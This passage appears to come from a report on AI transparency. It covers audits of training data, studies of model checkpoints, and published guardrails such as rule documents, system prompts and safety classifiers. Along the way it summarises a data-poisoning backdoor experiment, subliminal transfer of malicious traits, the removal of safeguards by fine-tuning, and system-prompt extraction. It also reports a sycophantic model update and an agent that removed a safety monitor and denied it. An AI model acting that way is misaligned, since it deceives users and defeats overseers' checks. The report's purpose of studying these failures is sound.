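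Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples to find out how much duplicates inflate scores. They then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The second set of models scored about 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the half of the test that had not been duplicated. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 3 than for the two Qwen models. Halfway through training, there was no difference between the Olmo 3 models on these questions, and part of the later gap arose because the comparison model got worse.

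Ettinger and colleagues, of the Olmo team itself, compared training with and without the contaminated examples they had detected, and found that contamination raised some scores and left others unchanged. All of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into the data, but this did not improve the model's score on it.

It is also unclear what counts as contamination. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the Olmo data is such a function. Any large collection of Python code will include one, and a student who had practised on it would have learned some Python. Training on MBPP duplicates even raised Olmo 3's score on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%. The presence of a duplicate for every MBPP exercise is therefore less damning than it sounds, whereas the ZebraLogic copies were plainly a mistake.

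### Explaining what a model gets wrong

Released data can also help explain a model's errors. Drug names have standard endings, such as "-cillin" for a family of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about invented drugs such as "dimicillin". The models often treated these drugs as real and described their uses.

Mo and colleagues then tested how far three of the models rely on endings when the drug is real. They took 653 real drugs and replaced the stem of each name, its ending, or both with nonsense. In a multiple-choice test, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct definition each time. They calculated the share of the model's knowledge that came from the ending alone as:

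(P with only the real ending − P with a nonsense name) ÷ (P with the real name − P with a nonsense name)

If, say, a model gives the right definition a probability of 90% for the real name, 70% when only the ending is real and 30% for complete nonsense, the ending accounts for 40 of the 60 points, or two thirds. The smaller Olmo 3 model relied mainly on the ending for 120 drugs and mainly on the whole name for 115. For 384 others, its answers did not reliably differ from those about nonsense names. Relying on endings can be dangerous. When the researchers asked about antazoline, an antihistamine, the model described how naphazoline, a decongestant, works.

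None of that required access to training data, and a Qwen model whose data is secret behaved in much the same way. But Mo and colleagues needed the data to count how often each drug appears in Olmo 3's corpus. The rarer the drug, the more the model tended to rely on the ending, with a correlation of −0.21 on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This correlation is weak and doesn't prove that rarity causes the errors, but it suggests that developers could try adding more text about rare drugs.

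Bias is another kind of error that people try to trace to data. Ai2 reports that researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities have used its Olmo models and their data to study demographic bias in clinical uses, and to check whether models' knowledge ends at their stated cutoff dates. The C4 audit included an early attempt to trace bias. Dodge and colleagues asked a descendant of T5 questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver, without any information that indicated the answer. The model tended to favour Jewish people over Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". That fits the model's behaviour, but the researchers said they had not shown a causal link. Findings like these seldom force a developer to act, because a correlation doesn't break any rule.

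### What an auditor can miss

Auditors can estimate how much common material a corpus contains by sampling it, but they are likely to miss rare material. A random 0.1% of CommonPool was enough to estimate the number of résumés, but the same fraction of LAION-5B would have contained about one of the 1,008 confirmed abuse images. To find those images, Thiel needed lists of fingerprints that he could check against the whole dataset.

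An auditor may also examine different material from what the model was trained on. CommonPool is a list of links, so each user has to download the images themselves. When Hong and colleagues tried this two years after CommonPool's release, 21.4% of the links failed. Someone could also replace the image behind a link, and LAION computed fingerprints of its images in early 2023 to guard against this.

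Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch, because very little of it is needed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The training data included planted documents that began normally, then had a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase.

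About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Larger models were therefore no safer from this attack, because the attacker didn't need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment doesn't settle whether so few documents could implant a more complicated behaviour in a much larger model.

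Suppose someone hid 250 such documents among the 9.7 billion left after the Olmo team cleaned its web crawl. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have roughly a 1 in 3,900 chance of finding any of them. She would also have to recognise it, which would be easy with a page of gibberish and much harder with a competent forgery. She could search the whole corpus if she knew the trigger, but only the attacker would know it. The full data would be most useful after someone had noticed the strange behaviour, because a search for the trigger could then find every poisoned document and its source.

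An auditor who read and understood all the training data could still miss some influences. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then used the sequences to train a second copy of the original model. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

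They repeated the experiment with a model that earlier training had made malicious. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, while models trained on numbers from normal teachers almost never did.

The effect seems to occur because the first model, the teacher, and the second, the student, started from the same weights. The teacher's weights then changed slightly, and when the student learns to imitate the teacher's output on any subject, its weights tend to move in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small step of training. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a general message about owls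 that any reader could decode.

This is why an auditor needs to know which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. The text may look innocent even if it came from a model with a known problem and the same starting weights as the one in training. The Olmo team reported that DeepSeek R1 and two OpenAI models wrote some of Olmo 3's examples. Those models come from different families from Olmo 3, so on this evidence they are unlikely to have passed anything to it in this way, although Olmo 3 could still have picked up habits that are visible in the text. A company has more reason to worry if it trains a new model on output from an earlier version of the same model, and California's law does not require it to name that earlier version.

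### Only open developers get audited

Most of the datasets in these audits came from non-profits, academics or, in the case of Books3, one man. Google created C4, but most people could examine it only after another institution had posted a copy. Non-profits and academics appear so often because they let outsiders examine their data, so their prominence here isn't evidence that they are more careless than companies.

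Spiesberger and colleagues could find contamination in Olmo 3 only because its developers had been unusually open. They warn that readers who conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated would create "a perverse incentive against transparency", and they expect the larger corpora behind the leading companies' models to contain more semantic duplicates. Hong and colleagues concede that their privacy audit might encourage developers to be more secretive, though they point out that most were secretive already.

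Developers have reason to keep their training data secret. LAION lost the use of its main dataset for eight months and appeared in headlines about child abuse, and developers who disclose nothing avoid that risk as well as the legal one. Companies that release their weights are not much easier to audit. Of the 27 open-weight entries that Islam and Zaman examined, only one got the point for disclosing its public datasets, and none got the point for giving enough information to replicate its data. Outsiders therefore could not search those models' training data for ZebraLogic puzzles.

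## What do intermediate checkpoints reveal?

Dodge and colleagues could not show that the text in C4 had caused the bias they found in a model trained on it. To prove that, someone would have to change the text, retrain the model and see whether the bias changed too. Few outsiders can afford to retrain a model from the beginning, but they can run a branch experiment, which starts from an intermediate checkpoint and repeats only part of the training.

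People who don't train models can also use checkpoints, by putting the same questions to each one to see roughly when a behaviour appeared. If a model became more flattering between two post-training checkpoints, for example, they would know which stage's data and methods to ask the developer about.

### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public family of models that met all the requirements for this kind of research. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, and a second set of eight on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model saw the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order.

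The team published 154 checkpoints of each model. The first dates from before training began, ten come from the first 512 steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. A tool reproduces the exact order of the training data, so researchers can work out which data a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

The team's first case study was a branch experiment on gender bias:

1. They took a checkpoint from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, 7% of the total, and loaded its weights and optimizer state.
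2. In the text that the original model read from that point on, they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones.
3. They trained the copy on the altered text, in the original order, to the end.
4. They gave the same bias tests to the original model and the new one.

The team did this with four sizes of model, and with one of them they also repeated the experiment over the last 21% of training. On a test of whether models match pronouns to occupations by stereotype, all the retrained models made fewer stereotyped choices. The largest, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias also fell on a second test, but the scores varied so much during training that the team could not tell whether the bias or the test was unstable. They had changed only the pronouns, so that change must have made the difference.

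Their second case study tested whether models are more likely to memorize text that they read late in training. The team gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Memorized sequences turned up at a steady rate from the start of training to the end, closely following a Poisson distribution, the pattern of independent events with a constant average rate. Putting private documents first would therefore not stop a model from memorizing them, but it might still be worth doing because the developer could notice the problem before training ended.

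The third study examined whether a model's accuracy depends on how often the terms in a question appear in its training data. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy on arithmetic and trivia began to depend on this frequency after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly showed no such pattern, so an auditor who tested only those would have missed it.

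### Repeating part of a newer model's training

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) turned the branch experiment into a general method. A researcher picks test questions on which the model shows the behaviour, finds documents it trained on between two checkpoints that might explain the behaviour, edits them and retrains the model. For instance, to test whether a model learned France's capital from documents that mention both "France" and "Paris", she could edit them so the two words no longer appear together. If the behaviour changes, the documents contributed to it, but they need not be the only cause. In the paper's experiments on facts and gender bias, the obvious documents did not fully explain what the models had learned.

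Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used a branch to measure a single document's effect on a model. They started from the checkpoint that Ai2 had saved just before the midtraining of Olmo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, and repeated that stage on slightly altered data. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data and left the other out. The added documents replaced 0.197% of the stage's 12.2 million chunks of text, and every other chunk stayed in its place. Ai2 had already published the comparison model, so they did not have to train it.

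For each document, they calculated:

gain = (average log-probability per token in the new model) − (the same in Ai2's model)

The effect of training on a document is its gain minus its partner's gain, averaged over all pairs. For documents that were new to the model and trained on once, the effect was 0.0221, meaning the model gave each token about 2% more probability.

Scientific papers that the team never added to the data also became more predictable, by 0.0421, because the new model had trained on similar papers. Without the partners, someone comparing the two models might have concluded that the new one had also trained on the papers the team had left out.

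Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the same post-training, and 89% of the effect survived. They also measured the effect at 24 checkpoints during midtraining. Documents from the first 4,000 steps had lost about four fifths of their peak effect by the end. This loss was hard to see in the final model, where early and late documents looked much alike. A checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on a particular document would probably be a better place to look for traces of it. Even then, a single document is hard to detect. With the team's main test set to wrongly flag 1% of the documents they had left out, it caught only 3.8% of those they had included.

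This experiment needed the weights, the optimizer state and the random seed that fixed the order of the data, all of which Ai2 had released. Without the optimizer state and seed, the new run would have drifted from the original for reasons unrelated to the added documents. Weights alone are enough for studying a checkpoint's internal activity, and usually for trying a different post-training stage, since a new stage normally starts with a fresh optimizer state. A researcher who wants to change the data from the first step needs no checkpoint but must repeat the whole run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that such a rerun took 15 days on eight high-end processors for the first 100,000 steps of Olmo 2 1B.

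### Who taught the model to flatter?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have mostly attributed it to the post-training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. That explanation is convenient for developers because it makes users largely responsible for the problem.

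Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked it against the checkpoints of three model families: Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. They compared the base model, the model after it had learned to imitate worked answers (the imitation stage), the model after it had learned from the pairs (the preference stage) and the final model. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the final model had also been through a stage of training with rewards. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, another how often it echoed opinions the user had stated, and a third how far it flattered people who asked for advice. These are the scores for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, where higher means more sycophantic:

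| Test | Base model | After imitation | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Echoing opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flattery in advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The team ran three tests on three model families, which gave nine comparisons. In all nine, the model had reached at least 92% of its post-preference sycophancy score by the end of the imitation stage. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Developers choose the examples for the imitation stage, so this finding puts more of the responsibility on them. However, later stages can also contribute. Olmo 3's score for echoing opinions rose by almost 12 points during the reward stage, more than any score rose during a preference stage.

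The first row of the table is odd because the base model appears to give in most often. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) offers a possible reason. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 models. In each trial, they showed the model a short moral confession, such as one from someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy, and wrote the model's first verdict themselves. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Much of what looks like sycophancy in a base model may therefore be inconsistency.

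Huang and Cai subtracted the changes of verdict that occur without disagreement, so their score measures only the extra changes that disagreement causes. Olmo 3 7B's score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when Ai2 introduced examples of instructions and answers. Apertus 8B's score stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at the imitation stage. K2-Horizon, another open model, already changed its verdicts in response to disagreement at its first public checkpoint, so its public checkpoints can't show when this behavior began.

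Many companies build products on the same base model, but an audit of one may not cover the others. In the study, models from the same base gave in on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions the final Tülu 3 8B would give in on. Using its own checkpoint from the preference stage removed 85% of the error left after accounting for the model's inconsistency, while using a sibling model from the same base removed only 19%.

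### Other habits from post-training

A training stage's name can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. A model with no preference should predict heads and tails equally often, and base models roughly did. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct began to favour the harmless outcome at the preference-training stage. Olmo 3 Think, a sibling model trained for long reasoning, went through the same kinds of stage but never began to favour that outcome.

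The difference probably comes from the data. Instruct's preference pairs ranked chat replies, whereas Think's ranked stronger reasoning above weaker reasoning. An outsider with the checkpoints but not the data could have seen that something happened at the preference stage of one model, but could not have guessed why the other was different.

Comparing checkpoints can also reveal unequal treatment that isn't visible in the finished model's answers. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chatbots adapt to a user's variety of English. After post-training, ten open models replied to almost everyone in something close to Standard English, so they appeared to treat users equally. The researchers then measured how the preference stage of training had changed the probability of paired replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard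 English. In all ten models, that stage had favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

That result depends on an adjustment for how likely each reply was beforehand, and on a test that the team chose after registering its plans. In the preregistered analysis, nine of the ten effects were in the same direction, but only two were clearly different from zero. Kou and colleagues also reran the preference stage of Olmo 2 1B with extra pairs that rewarded dialect. Adding 20,000 pairs made no difference, and although adding 60,000 did, the model then began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

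### Does the effect of pretraining survive?

Some behaviour forms long before post-training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints on pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair expressing a stereotype. Olmo 2 1B acquired most of its preference for the stereotyped sentences in the first 6.82% of pretraining, and its overall preference then stayed fairly stable through post-training.

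In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3 7B's internal activity for patterns that correspond to traits such as being evil or sycophantic. They could extract these patterns after 0.22% of pretraining, and the finished model still expressed a trait when they strengthened its early pattern. This means only that the model could already represent an evil character at that point, not that it was evil. The preference training stage suppressed the two harmful traits the most.

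If pretraining has lasting effects on a model, a developer who publishes only its post-training data leaves out part of what explains the model's behavior. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested for such effects directly by varying the pretraining data and keeping post-training identical. Their models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens from Olmo 3's data. For one model, they inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents. Another AI model wrote the comments, judging the text by a written set of values. A second model received the comments only in the final part of pretraining, and a third received none.

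The team gave the models the same post-training, then tested them on moral dilemmas in which some choices were risky or deceptive. The model trained on the comments from the start made such choices about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them, and 19 points less often than the one trained on them late. With smaller models and a fifth as much text, the gaps were only about 2 and 4 points. The effect also depended on post-training examples written in the same style as the comments.

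Other results are mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports that pretraining text about AI can substantially reduce misaligned behaviour after post-training. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which midtraining's effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, and another in which they persisted through training with rewards. Minder and colleagues used only an imitation stage and say it is an open problem whether their effect would survive training with rewards, which large companies now use heavily.

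### What falls between two checkpoints

The usefulness of checkpoints depends partly on how close together they are. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a release with six, one from each major stage. People can use them to compare stages, but not to tell when a behaviour appeared during the 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. Ai2 published 267 checkpoints of one small model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), but even its releases have gaps. Yahia and colleagues found only six checkpoints from the first 30,000 steps of the main Olmo 2 1B run, when the bias was forming, so they had to use a separate run that Ai2 had released to cover the early steps.

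*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which a smooth overall learning curve hid abrupt gains in particular skills. A behavior may seem to start at a certain checkpoint only because the model could not take the test before then. Yahia and colleagues found that early checkpoints often could not give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, so they compared the probabilities of sentences instead.

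Bias scores can also vary with the random seed used in training. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in their seeds. The overall bias scores on one test were within 4 percentage points of each other, but the scores for bias about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points. A developer could fairly object if an auditor drew a conclusion about such a bias from a single training run.

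Knowing when a habit appeared doesn't settle what caused it, because each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five training routes that skip or reorder stages. Outsiders can do the same only if they have the checkpoints, the data and enough computing power. Most of the models in this research are also small, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Pythia's smaller models largely lacked the frequency effect that its larger ones developed, so the biggest commercial models may well have habits that no public checkpoint could reveal.

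### Checkpoints without safety training

Most intermediate checkpoints predate the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that publishes them gives everyone a version of its model without safety training, which is a reasonable concern.

The worry is weaker when the finished model is already available to download, because people can remove its safeguards, even by accident. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on ordinary teaching material, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in a few safety examples prevented this, but someone who wanted a model without safeguards would leave those examples out. An early checkpoint is also usually less capable than the finished model, so it is of little use to someone with bad intentions.

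This reply doesn't work for closed models. Nobody can strip the safeguards from weights they can't download, and the company can also filter requests and block users. Publishing a late pretraining checkpoint would give away much of the model's ability with none of that protection. For the most capable models, letting trusted assessors examine checkpoints in confidence is more realistic.

The Swiss team behind Apertus lets anyone who accepts an acceptable-use policy download the major intermediate checkpoints and those from each post-training stage (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*). This gives the team a record of who agreed and a way to send them updates, but the team cannot stop someone from accepting the policy and ignoring it.

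## What does publishing guardrails achieve, and what does it risk?

People who use a closed model usually can't read its guardrails. A company could publish four kinds of guardrail, and each would let outsiders check something different.

| Guardrail | What a reader can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Written behaviour rules | What the developer intends, and whether an answer breaks its rules | How the developer trained the model to follow them |
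| System prompt | The exact instructions that a product adds to each conversation | Whether the product still uses that text |
| Safety classifier with released weights | What it blocks, at any setting and for any group of users | Which setting and which other filters the live product uses |
| Safety training data | Which requests the model learned to refuse, and from what answers | How the model treats requests unlike those examples |

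### Written rules

OpenAI calls its behaviour rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, such as the ban on helping to create biological weapons, come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's instructions for particular products come next, followed by those of companies that build on its models, then those of users. Guidelines come last, and a user can override them without saying so. For example, asking for a realistic pirate voice overrides the default against swearing.

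Published rules help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Suppose a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and gets a list of ethical questions. OpenAI gives this response as an example of a violation, so the user has good grounds to complain. Without the Spec, she couldn't know whether OpenAI intended that response.

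Outsiders can debate changes to a model's rules only if the rules are public. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values (faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and dropped most of its style rules. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found the most basic commitments unchanged. But OpenAI had moved one rule, that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, though according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. OpenAI also added a root rule that the model must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation.

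The emphasis on values may make the Spec harder to audit, because an outsider can more easily prove that a model broke a rule than that it showed poor judgement. OpenAI had written in March that a good rule lets one reader write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking it. An old rule that refusals should typically take one sentence passes that test, but "act with care" passes only with good examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with hard cases. Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on character and virtue than on rules, so it would probably be even harder to audit. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* does give a sensible reason for emphasising values, which is that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

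### Do models follow the rules?

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, even though OpenAI's Model Spec forbade sycophancy. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback, but disclosed little about its behaviour tests until much later.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies against the rules published by OpenAI (46 statements), Anthropic (49) and Google (23). They had GPT-4.1 write the test questions, kept 20 for each statement, and used AI models to judge the answers. Their minimum standard was that a company's model should satisfy that company's rules when judged by the company's own model. Anthropic's model did so 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

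These figures don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that would draw out both good and bad answers. Google's score is the weakest evidence of a broken promise, since Google wrote those rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, not for the Gemini model in the test.

Some of the failures resulted from the rules themselves. Under OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm, models were supposed to give a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though someone standing over an unconscious person needs those instructions. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, and their audit was useful partly because it exposed a bad rule that OpenAI could rewrite.

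OpenAI has since released its own test suite for the Spec and reports compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the rise is artificial, because OpenAI judged the older models by rules it had changed since training them. When OpenAI revised the Spec in October, it conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

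In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should describe how they make models follow their published rules and report how well this works. This seems like a modest request, since a company that trains a model to follow rules presumably measures whether the training worked.

### Prompts and hidden instructions

A company can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, because it only has to edit text. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" on X without being asked. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May. xAI did not disclose who had made the change, according to Neowin, and it admitted that the person had bypassed its review process.

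xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every alteration. It also promised stricter internal checks and a team to watch for problems around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

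The prompts that xAI then posted described Grok as "extremely skeptical". According to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies that had made theirs public at that point. Anyone can now search a published prompt for political instructions, such as an order to favour a party or protect the company's owner, and complain about a particular sentence.

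But publishing prompts might not have exposed the May incident. An employee who evades review to change the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. To check, outsiders would have needed a dated record of every version that ran, because the corrected prompt would not show the text xAI had removed.

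OpenAI's promises raise a similar problem. It has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and to disclose significant changes it makes through them. These commitments are valuable, but only someone who can see the messages can check whether OpenAI keeps them. Even companies that pay to build on OpenAI's models may not know that OpenAI has inserted a system message, let alone what it contains.

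### How a classifier decides

A safety classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the chatbot, that judges requests or answers. It works in four steps:

1. The developer writes a policy that defines what counts as harmful.
2. The product passes the classifier an input, such as a user's request.
3. The classifier produces a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely the input is to break the policy.
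4. The product compares the score with a threshold and blocks anything above it.

Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are classifiers with downloadable weights. Some classifiers learn their policy entirely from labelled examples, so an outsider has to infer it from their decisions. Others, including gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy along with the input, so an outsider can edit the policy and see which decisions change.

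Suppose an auditor downloads a classifier and tests it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. She writes each request twice, once in standard English and once in a dialect. These invented results show how many mistakes the classifier makes per 1,000 requests:

| Threshold | Harmful missed (standard) | Harmful missed (dialect) | Harmless blocked (standard) | Harmless blocked (dialect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
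| 0.3 | 100 | 150 | 80 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 260 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 450 | 530 | 5 | 20 |

In standard English, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 halves the number of missed harms and adds 60 wrongful blocks per 1,000 harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the extra blocks would be wrongful. If 1% of 100,000 real requests are harmful, the lower threshold stops another 100 of them and wrongly blocks another 5,940 harmless ones. That might be justified for requests about nerve agents, but clearly not for swearing.

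The classifier works less well for dialect speakers at every threshold. At 0.5 it blocks 7.5% of their harmless requests, compared with 2% for standard English. Raising the threshold for dialect to 0.8 would cut wrongful blocks to 2%, but the classifier would then miss 53% of harmful dialect requests instead of 26%. Changing the threshold can't fix this problem, so the developer would have to retrain the classifier.

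The auditor can work all this out because she has the score for every request. Someone testing a live chatbot sees only whether it answered at the one threshold the company chose, and often can't tell whether a filter blocked the request or the model refused it.

### Whom real filters block

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran much the same experiment on filters for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from Standard American English into five dialects. NSFW-T, an open classifier with a threshold of 0.5, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% of their African American English versions and 43.8% of their versions in Chicano English, which is spoken mainly by Mexican Americans. One harmless prompt, describing an unmade bed with a laptop on it, went from a score of 0.07 to 0.69 when rewritten in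 African American English.

NSFW-T flagged some dialects more often than standard English, but it flagged Indian English about as often and Jamaican English less often. To test whether the filter was just reacting to unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typos to the standard English prompts until, on a numerical measure of meaning, they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos barely changed how many harmless prompts the filter flagged, so the differences seem to come from features of the dialects themselves.

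OpenAI's moderation service, whose weights are secret, hardly ever flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but its detection rate for harmful prompts was up to 4.6 percentage points lower in dialect than in standard English. A filter can therefore fail dialect speakers by protecting them less, as well as by blocking them more.

Kim and colleagues also looked for a cause by retraining the type of model on which NSFW-T is built. When they trained it only on standard English, the rate of wrongful flags for dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average, although this varied a lot between training runs. The gap disappeared when they trained it on equal shares of all six varieties, and nearly closed when only 1% of the examples were in dialect, which suggests that adding a little dialect data could fix the problem. But the test prompts came from the same collection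 as the training prompts, so real requests would be harder to classify, and no native speakers checked the machine-written dialects.

The researchers could not audit the filters inside commercial image generators such as Midjourney, because those are proprietary.

### The examples and the people who label them

Some of this bias comes from the people who label the training examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes two studies by Sap and colleagues. In 2019 they found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. In 2022 they found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and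 less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

A developer that publishes safety data should include the instructions it gave annotators and some information about who they were. An auditor with only the examples and labels could see what the annotators decided, but not that better instructions might have led them to decide differently.

Similar problems affect reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training in place of human judges. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences when the text was in African American Language. The models also steered conversations towards White Mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

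The Apertus release shows how much a developer can publish. Xu and colleagues released the charter that states the model's principles, the worked examples the model learned from, a pool of scored answers and the preference pairs made from them. Their report also includes the instructions for the AI judges that scored the answers, and the chatbot's system prompt. From these materials, a reader can see that only the smaller of the two Apertus 1.5 models went through the final training stage devoted to the charter, whereas someone who had read only the charter would probably assume that both did.

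### Does secrecy make guardrails safer?

People who want to defeat a filter can also study it once it is published. Security engineers usually reply to this worry that secret designs leak sooner or later, and that publishing a design attracts experts who find its flaws and report them. This reply goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

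This works for ciphers because a key is small, random and easy to replace. A learned filter has no equivalent. It makes mistakes that its developer can't list in advance, and someone with a copy can look for them in private, without an account the company could suspend. The defender has to fix a great many mistakes because an attacker may need only one. Fixing them means retraining the filter, and the retrained version may well share some of the old one's mistakes.

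Keeping guardrails secret also protects them less than it seems to. People have extracted system prompts that companies never published, and anyone can test a live product by using it. Kim and colleagues accept that their findings could help people get harmful requests past filters, but argue that disclosure does more good than harm because the flaws affect whole communities. They published all their text prompts but withheld the generated images, some of which were harmful.

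The case for publishing written rules and system prompts is strong. Someone who learns that a chatbot must refuse to help make nerve agents has learned nothing useful, and a prompt that works only while it is secret offers little protection. Whether to publish a classifier is a harder question, and the answer should depend on how much damage a missed request could do. A company can reasonably release a filter against insults. If the filter guards against biological weapons, the company could instead publish the policy and the error rates for each group of users, and let embedded assessors test the filter itself. Safety data also varies in risk. Examples of refusals are mostly harmless to publish, but detailed dangerous answers collected to teach a classifier what to block are not.

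### Is the published guardrail the one in use?

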